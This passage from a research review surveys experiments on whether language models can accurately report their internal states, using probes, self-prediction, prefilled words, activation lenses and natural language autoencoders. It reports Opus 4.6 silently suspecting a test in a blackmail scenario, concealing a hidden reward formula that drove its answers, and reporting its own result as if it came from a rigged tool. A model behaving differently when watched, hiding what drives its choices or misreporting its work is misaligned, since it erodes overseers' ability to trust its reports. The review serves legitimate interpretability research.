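where p is the probability that a probe assigns to, for example, positive sentiment. In a second condition the score is 100 minus this number, and in a third it is random. Someone who reads the transcript sees one sentence over and over with a series of numbers, and can't tell what the numbers measure.

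The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models on sentiment, morality and truth. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe reading rose over the 50 turns in all three conditions, even when the score was random. The models also became more likely to call the sentence positive in all three. If the researchers had tested only the first condition, the rise would have looked like successful control. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets, so Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

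This result doesn't settle whether models can report such states. People can tell that they are hungry without being able to stop being hungry, and the same might be true of models. *Control* can also mean several things. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model could raise its score when it is free to vary the sentence. It could choose sentences like those that scored well, use access to its own activations to choose sentences, or change how it processes a sentence no matter who wrote it. If another model writes the sentences, the second explanation is impossible, so the experimenter only has to separate the other two.

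Lindsey also kept the written sentence constant in an experiment where he told a model to "think about" aquariums while copying the sentence out. The model represented aquariums more strongly than when he told it not to think about them.

The state is natural and the written sentence doesn't reveal it, but anyone who had read the prompt would guess "aquariums". Lindsey also didn't ask the model what it had been thinking about, so the experiment is evidence that a model can adjust its activations when told to, but not that it can report them.

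A small change would turn this experiment into a test of reporting. The prompt could list 20 words and tell the model to choose one and think about it, without naming it, while writing the sentence. The experimenter could then use the concept vectors to see which word the model represented most strongly, and ask the model which one it had chosen. The prompt would not reveal the chosen word to an outside reader, but the reader might still guess it, because models tend to choose some words more often than others, as the many wrong guesses of "apple" in injection tests suggest. The outside reader should therefore be another model that sees the same list and tries to guess.

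### Ratings of mood over a conversation

None of these tests resembles a user asking an assistant how it is doing. The closest is Martorell and Bianchi's study, in which chat models rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Its current version, *Don't Ask*, found that the ratings reveal very little about the model's state before the question. The first version, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

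Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the user. The researchers asked each rating question on a separate copy of the conversation, so no earlier question could influence a later answer. A model's most likely digit hardly changes from turn to turn, so they used the probability of every digit to calculate an expected rating:

r = Σ i · P(i), for i from 0 to 9

They then compared r with a probe's reading of the model's last response before the question.

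| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Llama 3.2 3B, with four others | Eight, from three families |
| Conversations per model | 40 | 100 |
| Probe direction | Difference between two average activations | The same difference, divided by the variance of each coordinate |
| Main comparison | All turns together | Adjusted for changes that occur over the conversation |
| Variation in ratings that the earlier state explains | 12% to 54% in the main model | 2% on average, where there was a positive association |
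| Conclusion | Ratings are a viable way to track internal states | Ratings say little about the state before the question |

The adjustment matters because two quantities that both rise over ten turns will be correlated even if they are unrelated. But it can't explain the whole difference between the versions. Martorell had also found positive correlations, from 0.26 to 0.65, within the first turn alone, when nothing has had time to drift. And the current version doesn't reproduce the old result even without the adjustment, since 7 of the 32 combinations of model and concept then have a significant positive association and 11 have a significant negative one.

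A change in the probe readings looks at least as important. In both versions, Llama 3.2 3B rated itself as more interested as the conversation went on, but the probe readings for interest rose in the first version and fell in the current one. The same reversal occurred for focus. The current version also used different conversations, including 40 topics written to bring out particular states, so the probe may not be the only cause. Either way, ratings that moved in the same direction counted as accurate or inaccurate depending on the measurement they were checked against.

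Even if the positive result in the first version had held up, it would have been weak evidence of privileged access, because a model can tell from the transcript that a conversation is going well, and a second model could have rated the same transcript. Martorell defined introspection as a causal connection between state and rating and didn't require privileged access. The negative result in the current version is harder to explain by cues in the text. Cues can make a model that doesn't introspect look accurate, but there is no obvious reason they would make its ratings miss a state that the transcript reflects.

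### How the question changes the state

The ratings fail partly because asking the question shifts the state. The table shows the average shift Martorell and Bianchi measured for each concept at the start of the answer, in standard deviations of the undisturbed scores.

| Probe | After a question about that state | After a question about the length of the last response |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 |
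| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 |

By these measures, a model becomes much less interested when it has to rate its interest. The question's subject seems to matter much less than the request for a number.

The rating question shifted the probe scores and also removed most of their order across conversations. The probe score at the start of one normal response correlated at 0.41 to 0.58 with the score at the start of the next, but the score after the rating question correlated with that next score at only 0.00 to 0.17. Differences between conversations also shrank, typically to about a fifth of their normal size. If the question had only lowered every score by the same amount, a model that had been happier than usual would still have been happier than usual afterwards, and its ratings could still have put the conversations in the right order.

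The ratings loosely follow the state that the question produces. Among the combinations with a significant positive association, the state after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 2.0% for the state before it.

The size of the shift may partly reflect how the researchers made the probes. Their system prompt for a bored assistant told the model to keep its responses minimal, and the rating question similarly tells the model to output only a number. The probe for interest may be detecting that the model is about to give a very short answer, which would explain why this probe moved the most. The prompts for impulsivity asked for quick action without long planning, so a similar explanation could apply there. Asking the model to give its rating within a full paragraph would show how much of the shift comes from the form of the answer. If the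 shift nearly disappeared, a better question might recover some of the information that the current one destroys.

### What a probe reading establishes

All of these studies treat a measurement of the activations as the correct answer, but a model may not use a property that a probe can read. Martorell and Bianchi cite earlier work on probing to point out that an activation can't contain more information about a property than the input does, so a probe shows how easy the information is to extract. A model may also fail to report information that is easy to extract, since a probe identified injected pain almost perfectly in models that hardly ever named it.

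Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes in two ways. First, they steered each model along each probe direction and asked another model which of two responses sounded, for example, happier. This judge chose the intended response in 63% to 97% of pairs. Second, they asked the models during the conversations to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, and did the same for the other concepts. The probe scores differed in the expected direction for every model and concept. So the directions are related to how happy a response sounds, but a model can write a happy response without being in a state that should be called happiness, and the probe would give the same score.

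A probe may also measure someone else's state instead of the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose work Martorell and Bianchi cite, found that emotion probes track the emotions of any character in the text, not just the model's. If a user describes a bad week, a low wellbeing score could reflect the user's mood. If the model then rated itself as content, its rating would look inaccurate even if it were right.

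Some simple arithmetic shows how bad a probe would have to be to hide accurate ratings. Suppose the ratings and the probe are both related to the model's true state, and their errors are independent. Then

share of rating variation that the probe explains = (share that the state explains) × (share of probe variation that comes from the state)

If the true state explained half of the variation in the ratings, the observed figure of 2% would mean that the probe shared only 4% of its variation with the state (0.02 ÷ 0.5), so the two would be almost unrelated. That seems unlikely for probes that passed both checks, but it is possible, because the checks used deliberately happy and sad responses, and the differences within ordinary conversations are much smaller.

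Beliefs are harder to measure than moods because a model has to represent a claim in order to reject it. A model that reasons "the user says New York, but the capital is really Paris" still represents New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over many tokens and layers so that a passing mention counts for little, but a claim that the model argues against at length could still score highly. Probes that separate true statements from false ones have a different weakness, since they may track whether a statement is correct or coherent rather than whether the model believes it.

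Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore define a belief by its influence on behaviour, and they tested that influence directly. They strengthened the representation of the answer that the model had not chosen, then let the model continue reasoning. Its preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, where chance is 50%. This is better evidence that the representation plays a part in the decision than a probe reading is. However, they counted any movement towards the answer as a success, however small, so the figures don't show how often the model changed its answer. The strengthened representation was also an induced state, even though it came from the model's own reasoning.

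## Ground truth from behaviour, decisions and traced computation

Besides using a probe to measure a natural state, researchers can observe what a model does, record whether it chose a word itself, change the evidence it receives, or trace how it computed an answer. They can check a self-report against any of these, but no single method works for all three of beliefs, goals and reasoning.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

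Behaviour is the easiest to check, because a researcher can run the model. In *Looking Inward*, models answered hypothetical questions about their response to a given prompt, such as what its second character would be, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would be the more wealth-seeking option. The researchers then gave the same model the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction. They asked about a property of the response because a model could predict the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

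Without training, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
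|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model has the advantage when it predicts itself, so general capability can't explain the gap. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% as the number of examples grew.

A further experiment helps show whether the models were relying on stored self-knowledge. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where the model's behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Answers memorised in the earlier training would have matched the old behaviour. But the second round of training changed the weights,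 so the result doesn't show that a model would notice a temporary change in its state.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they could hardly compute the whole response in one pass. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but not that the model would be representing its own states.

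A model that simulates itself can report its dispositions, and perhaps goals that show up in a single choice, without access to the reasoning behind the choice. The self-prediction advantage also disappeared on one of the more useful questions, whether the model would be swayed by hints or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

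### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model might predict itself best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to *Looking Inward* in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, a different study from the one on sampling temperature. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and much else, and fine-tuning them on the same examples doesn't remove those differences.

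Their own experiment used 21 open-weight models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. The ground truth was the probability that a model assigns to a sentence. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical one S₂ that is nearly identical, they calculated

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a stated preference from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

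On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation within a model was not significantly higher than the correlation with a twin or with another model of the same family. The correlation with unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. Once Song and colleagues controlled for how closely two models' direct preferences agreed, being the same model did not raise the correlation. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result, even when the text was a random sequence of words and there was no right answer.

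That last analysis has a weakness, though. Suppose A's stated preferences come entirely from its own probabilities, plus some random error. Then

corr(stated A, direct B) = corr(stated A, direct A) × corr(direct A, direct B)

The correlation falls in proportion as B becomes less like A, and A's correlation with itself lies on the same straight line. A regression that controls for similarity would therefore find no extra advantage for the same model, even though A was reading its own state. The small drop for unrelated models is better evidence against introspection, because it suggests that the stated preferences mostly reflect knowledge that all the models share. No correlation exceeded 0.25, so the stated preferences explained at most about 6% of the variation in the model's own probabilities.

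Self-simulation would also produce a similarity effect, so the two explanations are not really rivals. If GPT-4o predicts Llama by working out what it would do itself, it will often be wrong, whereas a near twin of Llama using the same method would usually be right. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and they give this as one possible reason their result differs. Training two OLMo-2 twins to predict each other would help, because if each did as well on its twin as on itself, the information would be internal but not private to one model.

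Lindsey does not count such results as introspection, but thinks models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions.

### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey's experiment with "bread" has unusually secure ground truth. He *prefilled* the reply, meaning he wrote it in the model's place, so he knew that the model had not produced the word. The model usually went on to disown it. This half of the experiment involves no injection, and the state being tested is an intention, though it extends only to the next word.

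The model could recognise the accident by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by consulting the intention it had formed before the word appeared. An outside reader could do something close to the first, because "bread" doesn't follow from a sentence about a painting, so the natural half can't show privileged access.

In the other half, injecting "bread" before the prefilled word made the model more likely to accept that word. Lindsey tested this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and also tried a vector for a different word to check that the disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. So the model's answer depends partly on activations from before the word, as it would if the model consulted an earlier intention. But this evidence again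 comes from an induced state.

After accepting "bread" as its own word, the model also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind, though the real cause was the vector. A verdict can depend on the right internal state even when the accompanying explanation is false.

A test without injection would need prefilled words that don't look out of place in the transcript. A program outside the network draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the activations before a word are the same whether the program drew it or someone else inserted it. At most, the model has access to how likely the word was, so the test couldn't just compare words the model wrote with equally likely inserted ones. A researcher could instead look for pairs of words to which a second model assigns equal probability but the tested model does not, prefill one or the other, and ask the tested model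 whether it meant that word. If it said it hadn't meant the words it had given low probability, it would be making a distinction that a reader of the transcript could not.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing reports of representations that arise naturally. Its main tool, the *Jacobian lens*, refines the logit lens by measuring how a small change to an activation would, on average, change what the model says now or later:

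J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) ÷ ∂h(chosen layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

The average runs over token positions t and t′ and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word stood out in the lens. Across 14 categories, the lens usually ranked ten candidate words in much the same order as the model's output probabilities did. The researchers had not altered the activations, so this is a report of a natural state. However, they expected some agreement because the lens identifies representations by their effect on what the model says. A reading taken immediately before a word may only capture the model preparing to say it.

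Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. They used a prompt like Lindsey's and started the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, although nothing had been injected. The most likely next word was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" in the user's message, at the comma after "If so". The seemingly random guess may therefore have come from a representation that existed before the model began to answer, and the same could be true of "apple" in other models.

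The researchers then injected other concepts into the user's message, and the model reported them in most trials. A test on natural states could instead vary the wording of the prompt and check whether the word in the lens and the word in the report change together.

The same study adds to the evidence that asking a model about a state creates that state. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the task was to predict that word, the model chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top words in the lens. When the model was asked for the word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three places in the same passage. The model used the property both times but seems to have put it into a reportable form only when asked about it.

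### Changing what the model has reason to believe

Claude models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Safety researchers want to know when this happens, because a model may behave better during a test, but they can't tell for certain what a model believes from its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for this suspicion in activations from Claude Opus 4.6.

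A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation h into a short written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training the pair minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to carry information about the activation. The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions stay readable largely because both copies start by learning from text summaries written by another Claude model. They can still be wrong, and often invent details of the text the model was reading, so the researchers put more trust in broad themes that recur across tokens.

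In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this description directly, but they could create conditions in which the suspicion should be stronger or weaker and see whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

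They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

- Among transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 of 50 counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.
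- Steering towards the idea of being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting the prompts to sound more like real users left the rate equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The ground truth here gives a direction but not a value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes 20% of the time that it is in a test. If the tokens were independent, about one suspicious description in 225 would be enough for 20% of transcripts to count as suspicious. In the blackmail test, the method found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

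Cues in the text are a problem here too. Some of the descriptions that counted as suspicious mention a "GPQA-style question" or the format of a well-known coding benchmark, but a model can recognise an exam question without believing it is being tested. Rewriting the question doesn't separate the two, because it removes the exam format along with the grounds for suspicion. Steering can produce suspicion without changing the prompt, but that suspicion is induced rather than natural.

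These experiments didn't test what Opus 4.6 says when asked whether it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention asking afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but they caution against relying on the answer because the model might reach a new conclusion while answering, or might lie. Still, the same manipulations could provide a modest test of self-reports. A researcher could ask Opus 4.6 the question after both the original prompts and the realistic versions, then have a second model answer it from the same transcripts. If Opus 4.6's answers tracked its own earlier activations more closely than the second model's answers did, they would reflect more than a fresh reading of the transcript. The approach should extend to any belief that researchers know how to strengthen or weaken with evidence.

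### Reasons and traced computation

Changing the input can also reveal why a model made a choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a system prompt with a reward formula that favoured even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The formula therefore caused the switch, and a correct explanation of why the model said 42, for example, would have to mention the reward. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

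The comparison identifies the cause but not the steps in between. To find these steps, researchers use *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. Anthropic's researchers used one to examine a case in which Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so the user would naturally have assumed the number came from the tool.

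The graph, however, showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote the final answer, it drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported number. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the answer, and had not planned to deceive.

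Models can also give a false account when they do explain themselves. Lindsey cites earlier tracing work in which models did not accurately describe the mechanisms they used for calculations. This could happen because the training text contains many instructions for adding by carrying digits, which a model can repeat whether or not it added that way. The same tracing work found that a model's mechanism for judging whether it knows about a person or thing seems to operate separately from the mechanism that retrieves the facts. A model that correctly says "I know this" may therefore be relying on a separate estimate rather than on retrieving the facts.

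Tracing a model's computation gives the most direct ground truth for its reasoning, but it currently covers only short computations, one example at a time, and the resulting graph is an estimate. Free-form explanations are also hard to score against a graph. For example, "I worked it out" is true of Opus 4.6's answer but gives little information about how the model reached it.

A better version of the rigged-tool test would have the tool return the correct answer, 491, and ask the model whether it had relied on the tool or on its own calculation. The transcript would not show which it had used, but a graph could. The researcher would repeat this over many problems and compare the model's answers with the graphs. This would not require altering the model, and a second model with the same transcript would have little evidence for an answer.

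### A test that combines the controls

These methods can show whether a report of a natural state is accurate, but not whether success on an induced state predicts that accuracy. Finding out requires testing both kinds of state with the same concepts, question and strengths. Earlier studies have supplied most of what this test needs, but nobody appears to have run the combination proposed in this reference and described below.

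It would work as follows on an open-weight model such as Gemma 3 27B:

1. Compute each concept's vector twice, from separate sets of texts. Measure how far activations move along it, token by token, in passages that evoke the concept without naming it. This gives the natural range.
2. Write passages that each touch on four listed concepts, such as dust, bread, music and the sea. Keep those in which both versions of the vectors agree that one concept is clearly the strongest, but neither an input-only classifier nor a second model can tell which.
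3. Take other passages in which no concept stands out, and inject one of the four so that it reaches a level from the natural range.
4. Have the model summarise the passage in a sentence and stop any injection. Then ask which of the four concepts, if any, it represented most strongly while reading.

The strength for step 3 follows from the measurements. If v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the activation has the value v̂·h along it, and the required multiplier is

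α = (target − v̂·h) ÷ ‖v‖

The target should rise and fall from token to token as it does in natural passages. Where related concepts lie along a known curve, manifold steering could replace steering along a straight line.

Three other conditions use the passages in which no concept stands out, and the correct answer is "none" unless the vectors show otherwise. The first adds random vectors that disrupt the model's next-word probabilities as much as the concept vectors do. The second leaves the activations unchanged but includes a claim in the prompt that the model can't stop thinking about sushi, which is not on the list. The third, the text-only control, repeats the injected trials with the same summaries but no vector.

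Two differences matter most:

text advantage = model's accuracy on evoked concepts − best outsider's accuracy

injection advantage = accuracy with the vector − accuracy from the text alone

The outsiders are a new input-only classifier and a new second model, ideally a near twin. They must differ from the ones that helped choose the passages, because the selection ensures that those will do badly. The results in the table are invented. Random guessing among the four concepts would be right 25% of the time.

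| Evoked by text: model / best outsider | Injected: with vector / text only | Names a concept when none stands out: random vector / odd prompt | What the result would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% | 50% / 27% | 4% / 5% | The model can report both kinds of state, so injection is a fair guide for these concepts |
| 30% / 30% | 50% / 27% | 4% / 5% | The model can report the injected concept but not the natural one |
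| 50% / 30% | 27% / 27% | 4% / 5% | Injection misses an ability that works on natural states |
| 30% / 30% | 30% / 27% | 60% / 55% | The model notices that something is odd and guesses the concept |
| 50% / 48% | 50% / 47% | 4% / 5% | The passages and summaries gave the answers away |
| 27% / 30% | 27% / 27% | 4% / 5% | The model can't report these concepts at natural strength |

With 400 trials in each condition, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A 20-point advantage would be clear, but detecting a 5-point one reliably would take more trials.

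The outcome in the second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on injection tests. It could arise because the model detects injections by some feature that natural states lack, even at matched strength, or because the passages in step 2 are too hard. If four concepts are nearly equal in strength, the model has to detect a small difference, whereas an injection makes one concept stand out. The researcher should therefore match both the strength of the strongest concept and the gap between it and the next one.

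The result in the last row would be a reason to doubt that successes at higher strengths, such as Lindsey's, are evidence about ordinary states. The model could still have access to its ordinary states and fail because of how the question was asked, in which case a better prompt or a trained bias vector might bring the ability out.

Even the result in the first row would not show whether the two kinds of report come from the same computation. A researcher could test this by identifying the internal components that reports of injected concepts depend on, as Macar and colleagues did for detection, and resetting them to their ordinary values while the model reports a concept evoked by text. If accuracy fell to the outsider's level, both kinds of report would depend on the same components. If it stayed at 50%, the model would have a separate way of reporting natural states, which injection experiments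 would not measure.
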